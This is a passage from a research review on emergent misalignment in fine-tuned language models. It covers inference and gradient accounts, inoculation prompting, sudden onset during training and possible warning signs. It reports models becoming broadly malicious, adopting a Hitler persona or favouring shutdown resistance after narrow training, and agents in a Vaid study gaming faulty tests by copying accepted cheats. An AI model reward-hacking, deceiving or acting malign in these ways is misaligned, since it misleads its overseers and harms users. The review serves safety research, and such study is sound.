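| Money | 2% | 60% | 2.6% | 58% |

Each bad coding answer multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 50, so two of them multiply the odds by 2,500 and raise the saboteur's probability from 1% to 96%. The training data contain nothing about medicine or money, but the model predicts bad answers on those subjects too because it is predicting the same character in all three domains.

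The table leaves out a third possibility, a character who sabotages code but is careful about everything else. This character explains the bad code exactly as well as the general saboteur does, so training on more bad coding answers doesn't change the ratio between the two characters' probabilities. On the inference account, then, the change in behaviour is broad because of the prior. Pretraining probably makes the general saboteur more plausible, because in human writing, people who secretly harm those who ask them for help with code are rarely scrupulous about everything else.

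The educational control fits because the formula includes the prompt. If a teacher asks for vulnerable code, the careful helper and the saboteur are about equally likely to supply it, so supplying it is almost no evidence of which one is answering. The bird names fit because the people who used them mostly lived in the 19th century.

Weak evidence can also add up. Dubiński and colleagues describe another dataset from Betley and colleagues, in which the assistant gives 90 short answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. Many people like Wagner, but very few match all 90 answers. When a prompt used the same unusual formatting as those examples, the trained model answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

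Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training text contained no German answers to imitate, yet the model responded in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin. This is good evidence that training can change behaviour through what the text implies about a character.

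Gradient descent doesn't calculate this formula, though, and the analogy is loose. After thousands of insecure-code examples, an ideal reasoner should be almost certain about the character, yet GPT-4o misbehaved on only 6% of the pre-registered questions. The inferred character might rarely misbehave openly, or the model might still be drawing on several characters. Either way, the account predicts the direction of a change much better than its size.

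### Inoculation prompting

If a training answer affects a model because of what the answer implies about the speaker, developers should be able to limit that effect by supplying an innocent explanation. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to request the unwanted trait during training, then removed the prompt before testing.

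In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to maths problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, it learned both habits. When every training example began with the inoculating instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues then tried one system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the broad misalignment from all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a more specific prompt saying that the model's code often had subtle errors also worked. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the result.

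One of the three datasets is awkward for the inference account because its answers are odd but not evil. They express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless "perceives" malign intent in them. That may be right, since someone who claims to enjoy out-of-tune recorders may well be joking or trying to annoy people. But if researchers can read malice into such answers after the fact, the account could explain almost anything.

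Tan and colleagues also offer a more mechanical explanation. A prompt that asks for a trait makes the trained answer less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In standard fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. An instruction to speak Spanish raises p for Spanish words, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

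Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a related prediction by rewarding models for answers that were both playful and brief. A model asked for brevity during training became almost as playful as one trained with neutral prompts, but its answers got hardly any shorter. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted how training with that prompt would change the trait. If the prompt brought out more of a trait than the training rewarded, the model ended up with less of it than it started with.

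These results support the explanation based on surprise, and they don't require the model to infer anything about a character, since brevity alone barely defines one. But the two explanations often make the same prediction, because an answer is surprising when it doesn't fit the character the model expects. A prompt that makes the answer fit removes both the surprise and the reason to infer a different character.

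### Why the narrow lesson is harder to keep

Under the inference account, the general saboteur has a higher prior than the narrow one, but the account doesn't explain what a prior is in a network's weights. To find out, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give bad advice in only one domain and compared it with a generally misaligned model (*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*).

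The narrow model was surprisingly difficult to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to medical questions about 60% of the time and to general questions about 40% of the time. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the bad answers to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with a smaller share it didn't properly learn to give bad medical advice.

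What worked was a direct penalty on changes elsewhere. The researchers trained the model to minimise

loss = (loss on bad medical answers) + λ × (divergence from the original model on other subjects)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two sets of predictions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model can represent a narrow solution, which leaves the question of why ordinary training doesn't find it.

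Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three settings: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA update, and a rank-32 LoRA update. To measure efficiency, they scaled each learned change and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change. It also fitted the medical data better when each solution was at its best size.

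To measure stability, they mixed each learned change x with random noise y perpendicular to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

As ε increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one. The researchers also found that the general solution influenced the model's predictions of pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same size. They call this influence "significance". The general solution's greater significance suggests that it uses a distinction the model already relied on.

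Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the same bad medical advice. The models became generally misaligned again. This follows from the efficiency result. The general solution has a lower medical loss, so once the penalty is gone, gradient descent can keep reducing the loss by moving towards it.

It may seem odd that a model fits bad medical advice better by being bad at everything. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and mistakes are expensive. Suppose it recognises 95% of the medical questions and gives the trained answer a probability of 0.5, but on the other 5% it gives that answer a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is

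0.95 × (−ln 0.5) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 1.00

A generally misaligned model that always gives the trained answer a probability of 0.45 has a loss of −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80. It does slightly worse than the narrow model on 95% of the questions, but its average loss is still much lower. This explanation is only a conjecture, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a narrow model that wasn't sure could assume that a question was medical.

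Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to try to steer training towards a different solution. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well while staying better aligned on other questions.

Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset, and that they ran no experiments on pretraining. The measures also don't explain the educational control on their own. Someone would still have to show that the general solution loses its advantage when users request the insecure code.

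Still, efficiency is a plausible way for a network to implement something like a prior. If the network learned in pretraining to use the distinction between good and bad advisers in many kinds of text, a small change along that distinction will affect a lot of behaviour, and it may also be the most efficient way to fit the new data. On this view, the broad change in behaviour is a side effect of reusing a concept that already had many uses.

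### Breadth as a by-product of gradients

A rival account, which doesn't involve a character, is that training strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task. If some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour, that behaviour changes too. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account and contrasts it with inference.

The educational control is the best evidence for distinguishing the two explanations. If only the trained answers mattered, the same insecure code should have similar effects whether or not the user had asked for it. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over several domains slightly strengthens its effect, which is weak evidence for inference.

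Nadaf's measurements of the first training step favour the rival explanation. In one control, Nadaf kept the insecure code but broke the connection between requests and answers. A step on this scrambled data pointed more directly towards broad misalignment than a step on the original data (cosine similarity of 0.032 versus 0.019). Scrambled data should contain less information about who is answering, so most of this initial push probably doesn't come from the model inferring who that is. But the first step is a poor guide to the finished model, because the total weight changes in three misaligned models pointed in that direction five to seven times less strongly than a first step on insecure code did.

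Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make a stronger case for a rival explanation. They argue that misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as ordinary learning does. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts. They measured each test prompt's distance from the training data as

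distance = 1 − cos(test prompt's activation, average training prompt's activation)

After harmful fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69.

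The simplest version of the inference account predicts instead that if the Assistant has become a saboteur, it should be one everywhere, regardless of distance from the training data. Li and colleagues' result counts against that version, although the correlation looks stronger than it would for individual questions. They averaged scores over up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the variation, and reported the best-performing layer of each network.

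The researchers also changed the format of datasets but kept the content the same. Turning bad medical advice into code, for example, made the resulting misalignment much weaker. The average reduction across their tests was 52.5%. In one model, the directions for misalignment from medical advice and from insecure code were almost perpendicular. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. So, at least in this model, different kinds of bad data do not all activate a single evil character.

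Other studies have found similar results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment depends more on the kind of task than on the subject. Models trained to be bad tutors were especially bad at tutoring, whatever the subject, while models trained to write bad critiques were less misaligned as tutors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.

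A more flexible inference account can fit all this, because different data may imply different characters, and a bad tutor differs somewhat from a bad critic. But the account becomes harder to test if every new pattern gets its own character. To be useful, it has to predict from the data which character will appear and where, and Li and colleagues' distance measure is currently better at predicting where.

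### Does low-rank fine-tuning cause it?

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that the training method may be responsible. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their open models with LoRA, which limits how much new structure training can add. If the optimiser can't build a specialised skill for writing insecure code, it may have to strengthen a character who already prefers such code. This would also be co-option, but it would happen mainly because LoRA leaves few alternatives.

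If Cundy is right, misalignment should be low both at very small ranks, where the model can't learn much, and at large ranks, where it can learn the task directly. Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three runs each, and on average misalignment did peak at around rank 50.

The evidence is weak, however. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, most of the effect came from two questions, and misalignment still appeared at high ranks. Cundy also had to store the model's weights less precisely for ranks above 192, which makes those runs harder to compare with the others. Full fine-tuning is a better test because it has no rank limit, and the *Peer Review File* cites work in which it also produced emergent misalignment. The limit on rank therefore can't be the main cause, though it may affect how much misalignment appears.

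### Cues shared with the training data

Another possibility is that the new behaviour depends on features that test prompts share with the training prompts, such as their format or wording. One of Nature's referees proposed a version of this to explain the educational control, suggesting that the model might respond to strong harmless cues in the prompt rather than infer that the user had good intentions.

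Dubiński and colleagues' experiments make this idea hard to dismiss. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and, as expected, found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they put the same questions in a prompt about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either kind of prompt. If writing insecure code on request implies nothing bad about the speaker, bringing back the classroom setting shouldn't make the speaker malicious. But GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with only 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

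Inoculated models had a similar problem. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler dataset with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never said they were Hitler, but with that instruction they nearly always did. Some also did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that inferred a character from the prompt's meaning should treat these instructions as opposites, but one that relied on shared words might not. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt led to far fewer accidental triggers.

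How broadly misalignment appears can depend on context. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked it to write its answers as Python strings. Many of the questions were still about everyday subjects, so a narrow trigger produced misalignment that extended well beyond code.

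The inference account can explain part of this. The helpful chats are evidence against a character who is malicious everywhere, but are consistent with one who is malicious only when the conversation looks like programming. The account may also explain why the same approach failed for Soligo and colleagues, since good and bad advice look alike and a model has fewer obvious cues for separating them. Neither explanation means the model is safe to use, because a test without the relevant cue would miss the problem.

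A fair test would keep the wording of the training prompts while reversing what they imply about the assistant, or keep the implication and change all the wording. How far the behaviour spreads should depend on the implication if the inference account is right, and on the wording if the cue account is right. The evidence so far suggests that both matter.

### Good traits should spread too

The formula isn't specific to bad behaviour, so a narrow set of good answers should also be able to imply a good character. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*.

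They started with Mistral 7B, a small model that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its responses to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal activity. Another model had written the safe responses by revising harmful ones according to one of four short constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics or obedience to humans.

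All the narrowly trained models became much safer in general, including on kinds of requests that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Even the least successful one gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether this happens simply because refusing one kind of request teaches a model to refuse others. They asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics and deference to authority. Models trained on consequentialist refusals agreed more with utilitarian statements, and models trained on duty-based refusals agreed more with statements about moral rules. A general habit of refusing wouldn't produce that difference. The other two cases add little, because the results for obedience were less clear and the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

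The spread of good behaviour may be harder to see in a finished chat model. A careful answer is expected from an assistant that is already careful, so under the formula it provides little new evidence about the assistant's character. It provides much more when the model has been behaving badly. This fits a result from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, in which narrow training on good answers usually reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero, regardless of which task had caused it.

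### Predicting which concept the data will bring in

An explanation of why training changes behaviour broadly should help people predict a dataset's side effects before training on it. So far, people have predicted these poorly. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Ye and colleagues describe a recent case outside the laboratory, in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

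Ye and colleagues automated the search for such datasets. Their system proposed sets of about 150 ordinary-looking requests and answers, fine-tuned a small model on each, and kept those that produced one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, without making the effect obvious to a reader of the data. It found 6,575 such datasets, and many had the same effect on larger models and other model families.

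The researchers then showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Because the search favoured surprising datasets, these figures don't measure how predictable ordinary training data are. Still, the gap between people and the language model suggests that the data contain clues that human readers miss.

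This limits how much legibility can help. Researchers may recognise a reckless adviser or a 19th-century naturalist once the model starts to act like one, yet fail to predict that their data would produce that character. The collection can also be used to compare the rival accounts, since researchers should be able to use each account to predict which datasets will change behaviour broadly, and how.

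## Whether the change in behaviour is sudden

Misbehaviour that spreads to every subject may still grow slowly enough for developers to notice it and stop the training.

### How steady evidence can produce a sudden change

A made-up example shows why a sudden change in behaviour doesn't need a sudden cause. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is a bad character. The odds, which are the probability that the character is bad divided by the probability that it isn't, then start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that each bad training example doubles these odds, which makes it much weaker evidence than each bad answer was in the earlier example of the saboteur.

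| Bad examples | Odds | Log-odds | Probability of the bad character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 to 99 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 6 | 64 to 99 | −0.4 | 39% |
| 8 | 256 to 99 | 1.0 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 2.3 | 91% |

The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by about 0.7 with every example. The probability rises by only 3 percentage points over the first two examples, but by 33 points between the sixth and the eighth. If the model misbehaves in proportion to this probability, an observer would see almost no change in its behaviour at first, then a rapid one.

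The starting probability determines how long the change takes to appear, but not how fast it then happens. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which takes between six and seven doublings whatever the starting probability. A character that began at one in a million would need about 13 examples to reach 1%, and would then become dominant as quickly as the one in the table.

The change is steeper when each example has a stronger effect. If each one raised the odds by 1% instead of doubling them, going from 10% to 90% would take about 440 examples. That would look sudden in a run of 100,000 examples and gradual in a run of 600.

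Fine-tuning need not follow this arithmetic, so researchers have to measure how fast behaviour really changes.

### Jumps that come from the measurement

An apparent jump can also come from how researchers score behaviour. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many researchers believed at the time that language models acquire some abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. Suppose a model does a sum whose answer has L digits, and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

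accuracy = p^L

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises its accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 17%. Raising p to 0.9 raises that accuracy to 59%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden, late improvement in arithmetic.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models by how far their answers were from the correct ones, instead of as right or wrong, and found that the models improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. Using too few test questions also made improvement look more sudden, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts looks unable to do the task on a small test.

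Tests of misalignment are open to the same objection. In a common method, a judge model rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. If training steadily lowered the score of every answer from 60 to 20, the misalignment rate would stay at zero for the first three quarters of training and then jump to 100%. Real answers vary in score, which would make the jump more gradual, but the rate could still change much faster than the average score. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claimed jump is more convincing if it still appears with different metrics, test cases and prompts, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

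Some jumps in ability remain when the metric is changed, so each claimed jump should be checked rather than dismissed as an effect of the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two exam-style benchmarks began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability of the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when models learned addition from different random starting points, their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure.

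A jump in behaviour can matter even if it appears on only some scales. The log-odds of a harmful action may climb steadily while its probability jumps, and the expected harm to people is proportional to the probability. The log-odds are mainly useful for trying to predict the change.

### A late, sharp change in DeepSeek-V3.1

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report the clearest case of a sudden change during training in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. Each run lasted about 40 steps of 128 examples, and they saved a copy of the model roughly every five steps. Each copy completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and a judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

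The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code. After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life. In one run, the gap between the two versions' average scores stayed near zero until step 8, then widened sharply and ended at about 3 points. By step 8, the model had acquired 93% of its final tendency to write insecure code.

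This order of events fits poorly with the simplest inference account. If the model wrote insecure code because it had taken on a malicious character, the code and the malice should have appeared together. The order fits better with the results of Soligo and colleagues, whose models moved from a narrow solution to the more efficient general one when training continued without a penalty. Longer training also brought misalignment back in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), where constraining selected internal features during fine-tuning had prevented it for one pass through the data.

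It is harder to say how sharply DeepSeek-V3.1 changed. Several hundred training examples separated one saved copy from the next, so the data can't distinguish a change within a single step from one spread over five. Schreiber and Goldstein also dated the onset of misalignment by treating the last copy that didn't differ significantly from its control as the last safe one. This method could have missed a small early shift, because it only detects differences large enough to be statistically significant.

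The effect was also far from universal. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their runs, and three other models did so in one of two. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe copy ranged from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. Larger models tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67, but that correlation depends heavily on a few very large models.

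Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether anything had changed before the visible onset. They took copies saved before that point and gave them system prompts such as an instruction to be evil. With three of these prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. Training had therefore already made Qwen3-235B much easier to push into misbehaviour, although the standard test didn't show it.

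That is what one would expect if the log-odds had been rising during the quiet period. But when told to be evil, DeepSeek-V3.1's early copy gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, closer to the secure version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%. Much more of that model's change seems to have happened after step 8.

All 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned with hardly any delay, and none had a safe copy later than step 4. On average, training loss had completed only 39% of its eventual fall by the last safe copy, so stopping early enough to avoid misalignment would have lost most of what the model learned. One reason the change appeared so early is that the test included questions about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of the training data. A change may seem late partly because the test covers subjects far from what the model is learning.

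A rapid change in a model's outputs may also have little to do with alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Arnold and Lörch (2025), who studied a rapid transition in behaviour during fine-tuning and broke it down into its parts. Alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change. It also deteriorated last, near the end of training, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Someone who looked for when the outputs changed fastest could therefore have dated the loss of alignment too early.

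The 3% figure means that a sharp transition in the text as a whole is weak evidence of a sharp transition in alignment. The figure doesn't measure how serious the change was, because a few words can turn good advice into dangerous advice.

### Looking for a jump inside the model

If behaviour changes because the network reorganises at a particular moment, that moment might be visible in its weights. Turner and others reported such a transition in a model with a rank-1 LoRA update. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *An Emergent Mirage*.

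They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. They also ran the cycle in the opposite order. To detect turns in the path that training took, they compared the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

turn = cos(v at t+5 − v at t, v at t−5 − v at t)

This is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses completely.

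In the first round of risky advice, the measure spiked at about step 200, but this didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment. In later rounds it had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. The size of the gradients was no more informative. Rao and colleagues conclude that no reproducible internal transition predicted the onset of misalignment.

However, misaligned answers still rose sharply soon after the risky advice began. So the study is evidence against a particular internal signal, but not evidence that behaviour changes gradually. In the toy calculation, too, behaviour changes quickly without any sudden change in what underlies it.

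Rao and colleagues used only one base model and mostly one dataset. They also tracked the direction of weight changes instead of the strength of any concept, so a persona could have strengthened abruptly without the adapter's path changing direction. Still, their result means researchers shouldn't assume that a sudden change in behaviour comes with an equally sudden change in the weights.

### Does misalignment follow training loss?

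Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that stopping training once the model has learned the task is an easy remedy. For the five affected runs in which the last safe copy had at least 90% of the insecure-code skill, this would have avoided misalignment with little loss of skill. Zhang and colleagues found less opportunity to avoid misalignment by stopping early, because in most of their experiments it increased steadily as training loss fell, with the loss plotted on a logarithmic scale.

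In the search mentioned in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues tried 29 learning schedules (rules that set how large each training step is) to find a better-aligned solution. They report that none combined better alignment with equal or lower training loss, but they tested all 29 on one model and one dataset of risky financial advice.

Some runs seemed at first not to fit the pattern. When the test had only 24 questions, one run could score 17 points out of 100 higher on alignment than another with a higher loss. With more than 200 questions, the largest such gap was only 2–5 points. A short test could also give a false impression of sudden change, because a 17-point gap between two neighbouring copies of a model would look like a dramatic jump.

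The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues compared runs that fitted the training data equally well. A run that stops early usually has a higher loss, so it wouldn't count as a better solution under their test. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how often the model wrote insecure code. A model can do this reliably while its loss is still falling as it learns the exact wording of the examples. Early stopping may simply interrupt the usual course of training before the misalignment becomes visible.

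The kind of data also matters. Financial advice is probably more like medical advice than code, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that with medical advice, misalignment appeared at the same time as the skill. So the delay they saw before misalignment appeared with insecure code may be the exception. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge in their presentation of the work that their 29 schedules may not have reached meaningfully different solutions. If so, the search was too narrow to rule out a better one.

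Smaller training steps might give developers some of the benefits of early stopping. OpenAI doesn't provide copies of GPT-4o from the middle of a fine-tuning run, so Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the insecure-code skill. They tried only one reduced rate, so their result doesn't show whether misalignment falls smoothly as the rate is lowered or disappears below a certain rate.

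### How quickly alignment returns

If a small amount of bad training can replace the Assistant's character, a small amount of good training might restore it. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

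The recovery was incomplete after 180 steps, when some kinds of bad behaviour remained above their original level on a wider set of tests. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another domain mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while good data from the same domain does more to reverse the original training.

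Such a fast recovery doesn't fit a simple version of the toy calculation. If each of 6,000 bad examples had doubled the odds of a bad character and each good example halved them, bringing back the careful assistant would take thousands of good examples. Training works differently because surprising answers change a model most, and after the bad examples, good answers are the surprising ones. The speed of recovery also suggests that the original Assistant remained available throughout.

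Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery, but it depended largely on a difference in answer length. Their model, misaligned by training on risky financial advice, became aligned again within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared, and the second round misaligned the model again.

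The length of financial advice should not affect whether it is reckless. The model may have associated one style of answer with recklessness and another with caution, so that switching style hid the misalignment instead of removing it. This fits the effect of data format that Li and colleagues found, and Dubiński and colleagues' finding that misalignment appeared only when prompts resembled the training data.

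The recovery that Wang and colleagues report may have a different cause, since they used a different model and different data. But a drop to 0.1% on a standard set of questions isn't enough to show that a bad character has gone. A better test would match the good and bad data for length and format, then question the recovered model in the style of the original insecure-code examples.

### Sudden changes without any training

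A prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing any weights, and here researchers have measured something close to the toy calculation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 examples of answers from a particular character, such as a narcissist or a psychopath. They also steered the model towards or away from the character. Their formula for the result is

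log-odds of answering in character = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and m is the strength of steering. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. In particular, b represents how plausible the character was at the start, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

As the model saw more examples, its probability of answering in character followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Steering shifted the curve, so a model steered towards the character needed fewer examples to adopt it. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at others. The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the character the more likely source of the answer, with a correlation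 of 0.97.

So a change can be both sudden and predictable, at least for yes-or-no answers from fairly small models. The formula describes average behaviour, and it worked only for moderate amounts of steering. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

An even smaller change to a prompt can have a large effect when models work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Some agents could also read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled by whether the system had accepted them.

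| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

For gpt-4.1, a single accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 60, while two more multiplied them by less than 3. In the toy calculation, every example has the same effect. Bigelow and colleagues also found that later examples have less effect, so this difference from the toy calculation doesn't rule out a gradual build-up of evidence about character. But we would expect this difference if the first cheat gave the agents something they needed only once, such as permission or a method.

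Vaid proposes both explanations. Two results support permission. A sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat when working alone, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without that sentence. Adding a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Other results support a method. Many agents copied cheats that the record labelled as rejected, and when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

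The change also depended on what the agents could currently read. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted then cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The tendency to cheat mostly disappeared when the conversation ended, so it was too short-lived to count as a goal.

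A group may change gradually even if each agent in it changes suddenly. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether that work had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of them cheated.

These results don't show that the accepted cheat made the agents take on a dishonest character. Every task was a programming problem, so the experiments don't show whether an agent that copied a cheat would also become more willing to lie about medicine or money. Vaid's only measurement inside a model used a detector for permission to cheat, trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents that saw the accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat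 without a label scored 0.35. To show that a persona was responsible, researchers would have to find a direction for dishonest characters that became more active when the cheat appeared, then remove it and see whether the agents stopped copying the cheat.

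## Warning signs before behaviour changes

In the toy calculation, behaviour changed suddenly although the evidence behind it built up steadily, so anyone who could measure that evidence would have had warning. The abrupt-change claim is that such warning signs are rare when training builds a goal from an existing concept. A useful warning sign has to appear before the behaviour does. It also has to be absent from runs where the behaviour never appears, because developers will ignore an alarm that goes off every time they train a model.

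Researchers have looked for precursors in several places, which differ in what a developer needs.

| Where the sign appears | What a developer needs | Does someone have to choose a concept first? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Test questions and a way to grade the answers | Yes, by deciding what to test |
| Activations | Access to the network while it runs | Usually |
| Gradients | The weights, the training data, and good and bad sample answers | Yes, by choosing the sample answers |
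| Weights | The weights before and after training | No, but someone has to interpret the change |

### Milder misbehaviour as a warning

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested whether some kinds of bad behaviour appear earlier than others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in six runs, using medical or mathematical data that was normal, mildly bad or strongly bad. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every two training steps. A judge model scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 for malice and for hallucination (making up facts).

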